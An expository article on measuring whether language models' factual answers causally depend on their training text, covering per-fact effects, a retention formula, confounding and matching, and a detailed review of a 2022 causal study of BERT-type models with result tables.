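# Do language models rely on the facts they were trained on? Causal evidence on forgetting, alternative explanations and generalisation

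## What it means for a prediction to depend on a trained fact

A language model is a neural network that estimates which words are likely to appear in a text, based on a very large collection of writing called its training data. Most language models complete "Paris is the capital of" with "France". They may have learned this from sentences in the training data that state the fact. But the two names also appear together in many sentences about other matters, and a model that only linked "Paris" to the name it most often appears with would give the same answer. So would a model that ignored "Paris" and chose a country that often follows "the capital of".

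Researchers who study causal reliance try to tell these cases apart by asking whether the model would still answer correctly if the sentences that state the fact had been missing from its training data. This matters to a developer who deletes a false or private text from the data and wants to know whether the model's answers will change.

*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) gives counts for the Paris example. The counts come from English Wikipedia and a corpus of books, the training text of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Paris appears in the same sentence as France 31,535 times and in the same sentence as Germany 3,042 times. The predicted word is "France" after both "Paris, the capital of" and "Paris is not the capital of". A model that relied on the pairing of the names and ignored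 the rest of the sentence would make both predictions, but so would a model that had stored the capital and was insensitive to the word "not". The example therefore suggests that the predictions depend on the pairing, but doesn't establish it.

### From training text to factual probe

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a model's training. The network begins with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The training procedure presents a passage, compares the network's prediction for some word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights to make the actual word slightly more probable. GPT-type models predict the next word from the words before it, while BERT-type models predict a masked, or hidden, word from the words on both sides. Neither procedure marks any sentence as a fact. A model learns Dante's birthplace because "Florence" was a good prediction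 in certain passages.

Developers often save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a series of checkpoints separated by batches of text. A researcher who has a checkpoint, the training algorithm's internal state at that point and the text in its original order can repeat one stretch of training. If the researcher changes the text first, the result is the checkpoint that the model would have reached on the changed text.

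Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). The fact's supporting text is the set of training passages that state or entail it. A factual probe is a prompt for the object, scored by the model's answer or by the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) built a widely used set of such probes in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* by turning each fact into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". They define a model as knowing a fact if it can fill the gap correctly.

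Petroni and colleagues also argued that a probe gives a lower bound on a model's factual knowledge, because researchers choose one wording for each relation and another might have succeeded. This is true of the wrong answers, but some of the correct ones may be lucky guesses, which raise the score. For comparison, they included a baseline that always predicts the most common objects for a relation, whatever the subject.

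A model's score also depends on which wrong answers it can choose from. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) study whether facts learned in English carry over into Persian, scoring the correct object of each fact against four false ones. One of their models answered 42.4% of Persian probes correctly when the false objects were chosen at random from the same relation. On the same facts, the same model answered 32.4% correctly when the false objects were similar to the correct one, such as other large Iranian cities in a question about an Iranian's birthplace.

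### Present, stored, stated, relied on

Discussions of factual knowledge in language models often conflate four claims: that a fact was in the training data, that the model stored it, that the model can output it, and that the model's answer depends on it. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

It is difficult to establish even that a fact is present in the training data. Researchers commonly search for co-occurrence, meaning that the subject and object appear in the same sentence or document. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) checked this method by hand on 300 trivia questions, reading one document that mentioned both entities for each question. Only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information. Counting documents that mention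 both entities can therefore greatly overstate how many support the fact.

Encoding a fact is also different from being able to state it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) sorts facts by whether a model has encoded them and whether it can produce them when asked. The model can state some encoded facts directly, some only after generating intermediate reasoning, and some not at all. It also gets some facts right after such reasoning even though tests found no sign that it had encoded them. It may have inferred these from other facts or made an educated guess, or the tests may have missed them.

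A model can complete a fact correctly without depending on having been trained on it. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model may complete with "Sweden" because it has stored the author's birthplace or because the name sounds Swedish. They examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier research had treated as cases of recall. Using indirect signs such as Wikipedia page views, they estimated that 510 of the completions were likely to rest on cues of this kind, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have plausibly memorised the facts. Testing whether an answer depends on a text requires comparing a model trained on that text with one that was not.

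### The per-fact effect

The quantity that expresses this comparison is the per-fact effect: the change in a model's success on a fact when that fact's supporting text is missing from training and everything else stays the same. Let D be the full training data, S the supporting text of fact f, A the training procedure, and M the score of the resulting model on a probe for f. Then

effect(f) = E[ M(A(D), f) ] − E[ M(A(D without S), f) ]

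where E stands for the average over the randomness of training. Suppose that a laboratory trains ten models on the full data and nine of them answer "France", and that it trains ten more without any text stating that Paris is the capital and six of them still do. The estimated effect is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The supporting text made a difference, and other parts of the data were enough for a correct answer most of the time.

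The definition adapts one from Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues' *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). For a single training document, they measure word-by-word accuracy on that document and subtract the expected accuracy of models trained without it from that of models trained with it. To avoid retraining for every document, they trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, and compared the models trained on a given document with the rest. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the same definition.

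The per-fact effect differs from this in two ways. It uses a factual probe instead of the document, because reciting a sentence is different from answering a question about it. It also removes all of the supporting text at once, for a reason that Zhang and colleagues' results illustrate. A notice in capital letters from the American Jewish Congress scored 0.65 on their measure, but a news item about stock options scored only 0.036, because models trained without that item still had others almost identical to it. Likewise, deleting one of ten thousand sentences about the capital of France would change almost nothing, even if the model relied heavily on the ten thousand together.

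The average over training runs is needed because a single pair of models can differ for reasons unrelated to the missing text. When Nadkarni and colleagues repeated the same training from the same checkpoint, on the same text in the same order, the results still differed. They attribute this to noise from spreading the computation over many processors, and they ran each condition three or five times to allow for it.

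Keeping everything else the same is harder. Kandpal and colleagues had to delete about 30% of a large web corpus to remove the documents relevant to their sampled questions, and the model trained on the remainder was slightly worse overall. Oji and colleagues added a control for this problem. They took a model trained on English, continued its training on Persian text, and tested it on 500 facts in Persian against the harder false answers. The model reached 46.6% accuracy with the full Persian corpus. Accuracy fell to 32.4% when they deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject of a test fact, which removed 8.5% of the text. It was 47.2% when they deleted a similar amount of text at random but kept every sentence that mentioned a subject or object, so the loss of text in general cannot account for the fall.

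Oji and colleagues also tried deleting only the sentences in which subject and object appear together. Accuracy fell to 40.0%, a much smaller drop than when they deleted every mention of the subject. They suggest that the model learns facts across sentence boundaries, as when an article names a person in one sentence and gives the birthplace in the next. The larger deletion may instead have lowered accuracy by making the model less familiar with the Persian names. To test this, they put the names back in neutral sentences, and accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. This result doesn't support the alternative, though the neutral sentences were repetitive, which may itself have lowered accuracy. Either way, searching only for sentences that contain both subject and object probably misses some of the text from which a model learns a fact.

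A prediction can depend partly on a trained fact. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that altered text can have a causal effect on a model's behaviour even if it is not the only cause and accuracy stays above zero when the text is removed.

### Why frequency is not enough

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so much of the research has instead looked at how accuracy varies with a fact's frequency in the training data, and has found a strong association. Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when about ten training documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, and more than 55% when ten thousand did. Frequency is also associated with models' internal representations. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.82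 between co-occurrence counts and a score for how close to linear a model's representation of a relation is, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone.

None of this establishes that the documents caused the correct answers. A confounder, which is a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, can imitate a causal effect. Prominence is a confounder here because famous subjects have more documents about them, and also more translations, more related facts and more predictable answers. In the Persian experiment, the model trained without any Persian sentences about the test subjects still did better on subjects that were frequent in the original Persian corpus. Oji and colleagues think this is probably because prominent subjects are also frequent in English text, from which the model had learned about them.

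Another possible explanation is that questions about rare subjects may be harder. Kandpal and colleagues found that human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But the people had the necessary background text in front of them, so their success shows little about how hard the questions are to answer from memory. The retraining experiment, in which the model's accuracy fell on questions for which many relevant documents had been removed, is much better evidence of a causal link.

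Causal studies usually report an average treatment effect, which is the mean difference in outcome between having and not having some cause, over a stated population. It is written E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)], where Y is the outcome, X is the cause, and "do" means that someone sets X to that value rather than merely observing it. The population matters because an average can hide very different individual effects. An average effect of 0.1 over a thousand facts could mean that removing the supporting text lowers the probability of a correct answer by 0.1 for every fact, or that a hundred facts depend completely on their supporting text and nine hundred do not depend on it at all.

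An intervention on training data changes the text and retrains the model to find out which text caused an answer. An intervention on activations changes the values that the trained network computes while it processes a prompt, to find out which component produces the answer. For example, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) disrupted the words "Space Needle" and looked for the internal states that brought back "Seattle" when restored. Only an intervention on training data measures reliance on training, because finding the component that produces an answer doesn't show which text the model learned it from.

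### Three explanations for a small effect

Suppose now that the measured effect is close to zero. It is tempting to conclude that the training text did not matter, but Elazar and colleagues warn against reading small effects so simply. Their study estimated the influence of co-occurrence and similar statistics without retraining, and the estimates ranged from almost nothing for some relations to more than 50 percentage points for others. In a short passage on these differences they offer three explanations, which apply equally to the per-fact effect:

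- The model had access to the fact in training but did not retain it.
- The model's answer has some other cause, which the study did not include among its hypotheses.
- The model acquired something more general from which the answer follows, so that no particular text is needed for it.

They put these forward as possibilities and did not test which of them applied to which relation.

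## Why a small measured effect has several possible causes

The per-fact effect is the difference between two scores, so very different pairs of scores can produce the same effect. An average effect of 0.3 could come from a model that answers 30% of the questions correctly with the supporting text and none without it, or from a model that answers all of them correctly with the text and 70% without it. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how the effect depends on what the model retained and on what it could have answered without the text.

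### The retention formula

Suppose that a model has read the supporting text of a fact. Let r, its retention, be the chance that it still has the fact when a researcher tests it. Let b be the chance that it would have answered correctly without the text, whether by a lucky guess, from a cue in the name or by inference from other facts. The model is right if it has retained the fact, which has probability r, or if it has not retained the fact but gives the correct answer anyway, which has probability (1 − r) × b. A model trained without the text is right with probability b. The difference between the two is

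effect = r + (1 − r) × b − b = r × (1 − b)

or retention multiplied by the chance of being wrong without the fact.

Cheng (1997) derived an equation of this form in a theory of how people judge causes. In one example, the rate of birth defects among children of women who drank during pregnancy is higher than the probability that alcohol produces a defect, because some of the defects have other causes. Cheng assumes that alcohol and the other causes act independently and that each can produce a defect without the other. Glymour (2013), in *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes*, notes that this is a "noisy or" gate, a standard component of probabilistic networks. Under these assumptions, the strength of the cause is the difference in defect rates with and without alcohol, divided by the share of children who would have had no defect without alcohol.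 For a trained fact, this means r = effect / (1 − b).

In the earlier example of the capital of France, nine of ten models answered correctly with the supporting text and six of ten without it, so retention is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this quantity the probability of sufficiency, the chance that the cause would produce the outcome in a case where both are absent. They distinguish it from the probability of necessity, the chance that the outcome would disappear without the cause in a case where both are present. In this example, the probability of necessity is 0.3 / 0.9, or about a third. A developer needs the probability of sufficiency to know whether the model learned from the text, and the probability of necessity to know whether deleting the text will change a correct answer.

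Both calculations require that nothing else differs between the two groups of models, which retraining is meant to ensure. They also require that training on the text never turns a correct answer into a wrong one. A passage about someone's birthplace could do this if it also names a town where the person later lived. If a text corrects the answers to 40 questions in a hundred and spoils 10, the measured effect is 0.3, the same as if it had corrected 30 and spoiled none. Tian and Pearl show that without this second assumption the formula gives only a lower bound, so retention in the Paris example could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.

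Applying the formula to averages is riskier, because retention and ease of guessing may be correlated. Suppose a model retains all the facts about famous subjects and could have guessed 80% of them, but retains only 20% of the facts about obscure subjects and could have guessed none. The effect is 0.2 in both groups. If the groups are equally large, average retention is 0.6, but dividing the average effect by one minus the average chance of guessing gives 0.2 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.33. Researchers can reduce this error by estimating retention separately for groups of facts with similar prominence.

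The formula also treats a fact that the model has encoded but cannot state as if the model had lost it.

### Three models with an effect of 0.3

The following three models are imaginary and their numbers are illustrative. Each has read the supporting text of the same thousand facts.

- The low-retention model has kept 30% of the facts and never guesses correctly. Its effect is 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.3.
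- The answer-prior model has kept all the facts. However, 70% of the questions have the same answer, and without the supporting text the model would give that answer every time. Its effect is 1 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.3.
- The inference model has also kept all the facts, but it could work out 70% of them from other texts. It might infer a person's nationality, for example, from a passage about the national team the person played for. Its effect is again 1 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.3.

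They correspond to the three explanations that Elazar and colleagues offered for small effects: lost facts, an unmodelled cause and generalisation.

If researchers report both scores and not only the difference, the low-retention model is easy to identify, because it answers 30% of the questions correctly and the other two answer all of them. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison for whole documents by plotting the difference between the two accuracies against their sum, which is high for a document that models predict well whether or not they were trained on it. The difference was largest for documents in the middle of this scale. It was small for the easiest documents, which models predicted well without training on them, and for the hardest, which even the models trained on them had not learned well. Many of the hardest documents were badly formatted or in foreign languages.

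The two scores are not enough to distinguish the answer-prior model from the inference model, or to tell whether the low-retention model forgot its facts or never learned them. Each question requires another measurement. The table gives the expected results, assuming the low-retention model learned all its facts and then forgot most of them.

| Measurement | Low-retention model | Answer-prior model | Inference model |
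|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the supporting text | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Score without it | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Per-fact effect at the end of training | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Per-fact effect soon after exposure | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Score without the text, names disguised | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Effect of removing related facts as well | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

Testing soon after exposure distinguishes forgetting from a failure to learn. If the low-retention model had never learned the other 70% of its facts, its effect would be 0.3 both soon after exposure and later. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) defines separate quantities for the effect of a text at the training step that uses it, at later checkpoints, and at the end of training. In the models studied, much of the text had a detectable effect at first but none by the end of the first pass through the data.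 The comparison is simplest for a text that appears once, at a known point. Text supporting a well-known fact is scattered throughout training, so there is no single moment at which to test.

A researcher can disguise a name by replacing the subject in the prompt with an invented one, then check whether the model trained without the supporting text still gives the original answer. A model that relies on an answer prior favours the same answer whatever the subject, so its score stays at 0.7. A model that infers the answer from what it has read about the person needs the real name, so its score falls to 0. But the score would also fall if the model had been judging nationality by the sound of the name. A fall therefore rules out an answer prior but does not show that the model inferred the answer.

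Removing the related facts along with the supporting text provides stronger evidence. The inference model then has nothing to infer the answer from, so its effect rises from 0.3 to 1. Facts of the same kind about other people should stay in the training data, because a model learns its answer prior from them, and removing them would lower the answer-prior model's score too. In real data, researchers have to judge which facts are related, so if the effect stays small, they may have missed some.

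### Several sources for the same fact

The inference model illustrates overdetermination, in which each of several causes would be enough on its own. In the simplest case, a fact has k sources, and the model would learn it from any one of them. Removing one source has an effect of 0, since k − 1 remain, while removing all of them has an effect of 1. The k individual effects therefore add up to 0, although the sources together account for the whole answer.

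One way to divide the credit is to imagine adding the sources to the training data one at a time, in every possible order. The first source added makes the difference, and the rest add nothing. Each of the k sources comes first in 1/k of the orders, so its credit is 1/k, or 0.1 if there are ten sources. The effect of 0, the credit of 0.1 and the group effect of 1 all correctly describe the same data, so a study needs to state which of them it reports.

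Single effects can also add up to more than the group effect. If one text names a person's home town and another names the country the town is in, a model may need both to answer a question about the country. Removing either text then has an effect of 1, and so does removing both, so the single effects add up to twice the group effect. Cheng calls such causes conjunctive and gives the example of a lit cigarette and a dry forest, which start a fire together. The retention formula applies only to causes that can each work without the other.

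Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured redundancy in a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They used 1,500 short question-and-answer records, of which 1,000 were unique and the rest formed 100 sets of five near-duplicates that differed by about a word. They trained 1,000 copies of the model, each on a random half of the records, and compared the copies that had seen a given record with those that had not. Seeing a unique record reduced the model's prediction error on it by 1.410 on average, while seeing a record with near-duplicates reduced it by only 0.495. Yet when prompted with the question, the models reproduced the answers that had near-duplicates much more closely, with an average similarity score of 0.363, compared with 0.070 for unique records. Measuring only the effect of each record on its own prediction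 error would therefore have made the records with near-duplicates seem the least memorised.

The five versions were only partly redundant, however. If any one of them had been enough, a given version would have mattered only when chance had excluded the other four, which happens one time in sixteen. The average effect would then have been about 0.09. Meeus and colleagues found a much larger effect, which suggests that each additional version still helped. Repeated statements of a fact in a large corpus may also be only partly redundant, though this experiment used far less text than pretraining does.

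An earlier study of group removal, *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022), comes from image recognition. The researchers trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images. For each test image, they fitted a linear equation that predicted the networks' output from which training images were present. The equation has one weight for each training image, so adding up a group's weights predicts the effect of removing that group. When the researchers removed groups of 10 to 1,280 images and retrained, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.96.

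They also looked for the smallest group of training examples whose removal would make networks misclassify a particular test image. Removing a well-chosen 0.4% of the training set was enough for about half of the 300 test images they tried, and removing fewer than 40 training images was enough for a fifth of them. So a prediction may depend on a small part of the data that deleting examples at random would probably miss.

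An equation of this kind treats effects as additive, so it cannot be exactly right when sources are redundant. Ilyas and colleagues accept that it will not fit every possible subset, but it worked well for the groups they tested. The larger obstacle is the computation required, which Zhang and colleagues considered infeasible at the scale of language models. This is one reason for the interest in influence functions and other estimates that avoid retraining.

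### The effect of a statistic and the effect of a fact

A study of training data may concern a fact or a statistic, such as whether a certain sentence appears word for word or which object occurs most often with a subject. Changing a statistic can leave the fact in the data. If the model's answer does not depend on the statistic, one possible reason is that the model knows the fact well.

Elazar and colleagues applied their method to an imaginary model that always gives the correct answer. The estimated effect of subject–object co-occurrence was 0.23 percentage points, compared with 100 for an imaginary model that always chooses the object that appears most often with the subject. For 25 untrained BERT networks with random weights, the average effect was 0.14. A near-zero effect would therefore be expected whether a model knows all the facts or none of them, and only its accuracy can distinguish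 the two cases.

The per-fact effect behaves differently. If a model learned the capital of France only from sentences that state it, removing those sentences has an effect of 1, and changing how often Paris appears with other countries has no effect on its answer. For a model that relies only on co-occurrence, the per-fact effect would likely be about 0, and changing the co-occurrence counts would have a large effect. Paris appears with France about ten times as often as with Germany, so France would probably still be the country that appears most often with Paris after every sentence about the capital was deleted.

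Generalisation, the third explanation for a small effect, therefore means different things in the two kinds of study. A model that has seen a fact in many wordings may be able to answer in any of them, which makes the effect of one exact wording small, but the model may still depend entirely on the supporting text as a whole. Generalisation can make the per-fact effect small only if the model can reach the answer from other facts or regularities. Elazar and colleagues raised this explanation in connection with statistics, so a small effect in their study does not imply that a model could do without the supporting text.

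A large effect of a statistic can also have more than one explanation. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that guessing is reasonable when a fact was missing from the training data, as when a model infers from the name Enrico Fermi that the physicist was born in Rome. They interpret the effects in their study as a lack of generalisation because the facts they tested come from Wikipedia, which the models were trained on. But a reasonable guess is also the best a model can do if it was trained on a fact and then forgot it.

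### Random variation between training runs

Because training runs vary at random, comparing a single pair of models cannot establish whether an answer depends on a text. At the success rates in the Paris example, if one model is trained with the text and one without, there is a 36% chance that only the model with the text is right, a 58% chance that both are right or both are wrong, and a 6% chance that only the model without the text is right. The measured effect is 1, 0 or −1 respectively, although the true effect is 0.3.

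Training more models reduces the error slowly. With ten models of each kind, the estimate still has a standard error of about 0.18, and reducing this to 0.06 takes a hundred of each. Ilyas and colleagues averaged 100 networks to find the true output for a single choice of training images. Averages over many facts are much more stable because the random errors partly cancel. Elazar and colleagues estimated the average effect of co-occurrence across 25 trained BERT models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their data. The effect was 17.83 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.58. One pair of models can therefore give a fair estimate of an average effect over a thousand facts, but may not establish whether the model relies on the text for any particular fact.

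Skipping the comparison models saves computation but introduces a worse error. Lesci and colleagues note that some measures of memorisation count any training text a model can reproduce, which assumes that b is zero. They consider this reasonable for long, complex passages, which a model is very unlikely to produce by chance. But the answer to a factual probe is often a single word. In the Paris example, assuming that b is zero would give an effect of 0.9, three times the true value.

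Lesci and colleagues also point out that averaging over training runs shows what models of a certain design tend to learn from a text, whereas a developer may want to know about one particular model already in use. Their method follows a single model through its checkpoints and compares the text it has trained on with text it never sees. This avoids retraining, but it estimates an average effect over many passages and cannot give the effect of any one of them.

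## Estimating effects without retraining: the 2022 study of BERT models

Elazar and colleagues also avoided retraining, which they considered highly impractical for large models and corpora. They used models that were already trained and a searchable copy of the training text. One of their examples is the prompt "Barack Obama was born in". Obama was born in Honolulu, but the city that appears with him most often in the training text is Chicago. They imagined a corpus in which Washington appears with him most often instead, and asked whether a model trained on it would answer "Washington". Their method estimates the effect of such a change from the existing corpus and model's answers, much as epidemiologists estimate the effect of smoking from records of people who chose whether to smoke.

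BERT-type models are far smaller than current systems, so the study's numbers apply to an older generation. But its method has problems that would affect a similar study of any model.

### Three possible shortcuts

Elazar and colleagues tested three hypotheses about how a model might choose an answer without having learned the fact as such:

- Exact match: the model has memorised a sentence from training and predicts the object that appeared in it.
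- Pattern–object co-occurrence: the model predicts the object that appears most often with a certain wording, such as "X is the capital of Y", whatever the subject.
- Subject–object co-occurrence: the model predicts the object that appears most often in the same sentence as the subject, whatever the prompt asks about it.

Each shortcut would lead to a different kind of error. A model that relies on exact match is likely to fail on a reworded prompt. If it relies on pattern–object co-occurrence, it will tend to give the same answer for every subject, and if it relies on subject–object co-occurrence, it will tend to give the same answer to different questions about one subject. A model can't use both co-occurrence shortcuts on the same prompt, because one ignores the subject and the other ignores the wording. Elazar and colleagues therefore suppose that it uses different shortcuts for different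 prompts.

### The causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B. Leaving out the arrow is also an assumption, because it means that A does not directly influence B.

In Elazar and colleagues' graph, a subject, a relation and an object together determine whether a fact is true. The relation also determines which wordings can express it. True facts influence how often a subject and an object appear together. The fact, the wording and this co-occurrence count produce the sentences that make up the corpus. Training on the corpus produces the model, which makes a prediction when given a prompt. Two further variables are the most frequent object for each subject and the most frequent object for each wording.

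The researchers drew the causal graph from their own expertise and revised it until they agreed. The data cannot confirm that the graph is correct, because systems with different causal relationships can produce the same counts and predictions.

### Backdoor adjustment

Researchers use the graph to identify which variables could distort a comparison. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, a 2024 work on causal reasoning, illustrates the problem with exercise and weight. People who exercise may also eat differently, so researchers who ignore diet may attribute its effect on weight to exercise. In the graph, diet creates a backdoor path, a path from the supposed cause to the outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the cause. Researchers can block this path by comparing people with similar diets and then averaging the results over all diets.

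The formula for this is

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

where Z is the confounder and the sum runs over all its values z. The formula uses the outcome rates that researchers observe at each value of Z, but weights them by how common that value is in the whole population.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model is more likely to predict an object because it appears with the subject more often than any other object does. Pairs of names with a high co-occurrence count may be easier for the model to complete even when the object is not the subject's most frequent one. In the invented data below, half of the pairs have a high count.

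| | Share with a high count | Predicted, high count | Predicted, low count | Predicted, unadjusted | Predicted, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent objects | 80% | 60% | 20% | 52% | 40% |
| Other objects | 20% | 40% | 10% | 16% | 25% |

The unadjusted difference is 36 percentage points. After adjustment, both groups have the same mix of high and low counts, and the difference falls to 15 points.

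Elazar and colleagues used a standard algorithm to work out from their graph what to adjust for. For exact match, they adjusted for the wording, the fact and the subject–object count. For pattern–object co-occurrence, they adjusted for whether the complete sentence appears in the corpus, and for subject–object co-occurrence, for how often the pair appears together. They sorted these counts into five ranges: 0 to 1, 2 to 10, 11 to 100, 101 to 1,000, and above 1,000.

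### Choosing comparable cases

Each case in the study consists of a subject, an object, a relation and a wording. The facts come from the probes of Petroni and colleagues, and the wordings come from a collection of paraphrases. Elazar and colleagues obtained the counts by searching BERT's training text, which consists of English Wikipedia and BookCorpus.

Most subject-object pairs are irrelevant, since no reasonable model would complete "Barack Obama was born in" with "math". The researchers therefore kept only objects that belong to the relation, which they call type preservation. They also limited the model's answers to these objects, so it could not complete "True Detective was originally aired on" with "TV".

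To test whether a model ignores the relation, Elazar and colleagues needed prompts with the same subject but a different question. Prompts for other relations were unsuitable because some would have the same answer, as when a person was born and worked in the same country, and others would require a different type of answer, which models are good at recognising from the prompt. They therefore wrote 194 "anti-patterns" for 35 relations, which call for the same type of object but are unlikely to have the same answer. For "X works in the field of Y", one anti-pattern is "X has never gotten to work in the field of Y".

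A few of the published examples don't seem to meet this standard. For "X plays Y music", an anti-pattern is "X invented Y music", but a musician who invented a genre presumably plays it. In another anti-pattern, "Writers from Y wrote the series X", Y is a television network, which may well have employed the writers of a series it aired. A model that takes the wording into account could still give the original answer to these prompts.

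The last step is matching, in which researchers pair each treated case with an untreated one that is as similar as possible. For subject–object co-occurrence, a treated case contains the subject's most frequent object. The matched case has the same subject and wording but contains the next most frequent object. The study gives these examples for Safari, the web browser:

| Prompt | Object in the case | Sentences shared with Safari | Most frequent object? | Model's prediction | Outcome |
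|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safari is a product of | Apple | 269 | Yes | Apple | 1 |
| Safari is a product of | Google | 256 | No | Apple | 0 |
| Safari was sold to | Apple | 269 | Yes | Boeing | 0 |
| Safari was sold to | Google | 256 | No | Boeing | 0 |

The outcome for each case is 1 if the model predicts the object, so the difference between the matched cases is 1 for "is a product of" and 0 for the anti-pattern "was sold to". A model that used only the name Safari would have answered "Apple" both times. The actual model's correct answer to the ordinary prompt could come from co-occurrence or from knowing who makes Safari, and its answer to the anti-pattern shows no sign of the shortcut.

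Both cases in a pair have the same prompt, so they have the same prediction. The pair scores 1 if the model predicts the most frequent object, −1 if it predicts the next most frequent, and 0 if it predicts anything else. Apart from the weighting by counts, the estimated effect is the share of prompts the model completes with the most frequent object, minus the share it completes with the next most frequent. The pattern–object comparison works the same way. For "Daria debuted on", the most frequent object with that wording is MTV and the matched object is BBC. The model predicts MTV, which is also the correct answer.

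For exact match, the matched cases concern the same fact in different wordings. For example, "Edmonton is the capital city of Alberta" appears in the corpus, but "Alberta, which has the capital city Edmonton" does not. The model predicts Alberta in both sentences, so the difference is 0. A weakness is that wordings in the corpus are probably more natural, which may make them easier for a model. The formula adjusts for wording, but matching within one fact cannot, because the two cases must differ in wording.

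### Results for the 32 models

Elazar and colleagues studied the original base and large versions of BERT, 25 other BERT models called the MultiBERTs, four sizes of a more compact relative called ALBERT, and one version of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. They trained the RoBERTa model themselves on BERT's data because RoBERTa's original training data is not public.

The table gives each average treatment effect in percentage points, with standard deviations for the MultiBERTs.

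| Model | Subject–object | Pattern–object | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 18.54 | 12.42 | 2.95 |
| BERT-large | 19.81 | 9.27 | 4.14 |
| MultiBERTs, average | 17.83 ± 0.58 | 9.12 ± 1.16 | 3.73 ± 1.18 |
| ALBERT-base | 14.51 | 3.10 | 5.38 |
| ALBERT-large | 13.95 | 8.15 | 6.32 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 15.18 | 6.69 | 4.24 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 16.52 | 6.47 | 4.89 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.83 | 16.62 | 5.39 |

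The study's printed formula subtracts the outcome with the cause from the outcome without it. A model that always followed a shortcut would then score −100, but Elazar and colleagues report 100 for such a model and interpret positive numbers as positive effects. *Robust policy evaluation from large-scale observational studies* gives the usual order, treated minus untreated. The reported results evidently follow this order, so the printed formula is probably a mistake.

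Subject–object co-occurrence has the largest effect in every BERT and ALBERT model. The exact-match effects are small. Elazar and colleagues attribute this partly to their strict definition of a match, under which even an extra comma makes a sentence different. They found no clear trend with model size.

Some of the smaller effects are hard to distinguish from error. For pattern–object co-occurrence, untrained networks had effects ranging from −3.52 to 3.58, which includes ALBERT-base's effect of 3.10. For exact match, the imaginary model that always answers correctly should have an effect of 0, because both cases in a pair have the same correct object. Its reported effect is 1.62, not much smaller than BERT-base's 2.95, which suggests that the groups were not fully balanced.

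A more serious question concerns subject–object co-occurrence. The same imaginary model would answer "Apple" to "Safari is a product of", and the pair would score 1. If many subjects appear most often with the correct object, the model should have a substantial effect. Elazar and colleagues report only 0.23, which they attribute to their experimental design without explaining how. In another of their sample cases, the prediction for "Paris, the capital of" is "France", yet the table marks it as not matching France. This may be a misprint, or the researchers may have scored some correct answers differently. If correct answers do count towards the effect, part of the 18.54 points for BERT-base may reflect knowledge of the facts. The published effects combine ordinary prompts and anti-patterns, and separate results for each would help to settle this.

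### The RoBERTa training run

In the retrained RoBERTa model, unlike the others, pattern–object co-occurrence has a larger effect than subject–object co-occurrence. Its subject–object effect is 12 points below the MultiBERT average, a gap of about 20 times the standard deviation among those models, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain it. Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT and ALBERT also train on a task about the relation between sentences, while RoBERTa does not. This difference may be the cause, but they did not test it by training a RoBERTa model with such a task.

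The researchers trained the model for 83 passes over the data and saved a checkpoint after each to track the effects during training. The exact-match effect stayed near zero for about 30 passes and then rose slowly to 5.39, while the subject–object effect stabilised after about 20 passes. Accuracy on the factual probes fluctuated around 22%, occasionally falling below 10% or rising above 30%. The researchers attribute the rise in the exact-match effect to overfitting, in which a model adapts more and more closely to its training text. If so, the model came to rely more on exact wording without any clear gain in correct answers.

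### Effects for individual relations

The averages hide large differences between relations. The next table gives the three strongest and three weakest effects for each hypothesis, averaged over the MultiBERTs.

| Hypothesis | Strongest effects | Weakest effects |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | religion 42.00, genre 30.89, member of 20.46 | original language of show 0.00, developer −0.22, continent −0.57 |
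| Pattern–object | member of 50.34, genre 50.31, original language of show 27.01 | part of 0.00, country of citizenship 0.02, field of work 0.28 |
| Subject–object | manufacturer 57.73, capital of 57.64, continent 50.78 | occupation 0.01, place of birth 1.93, field of work 1.96 |

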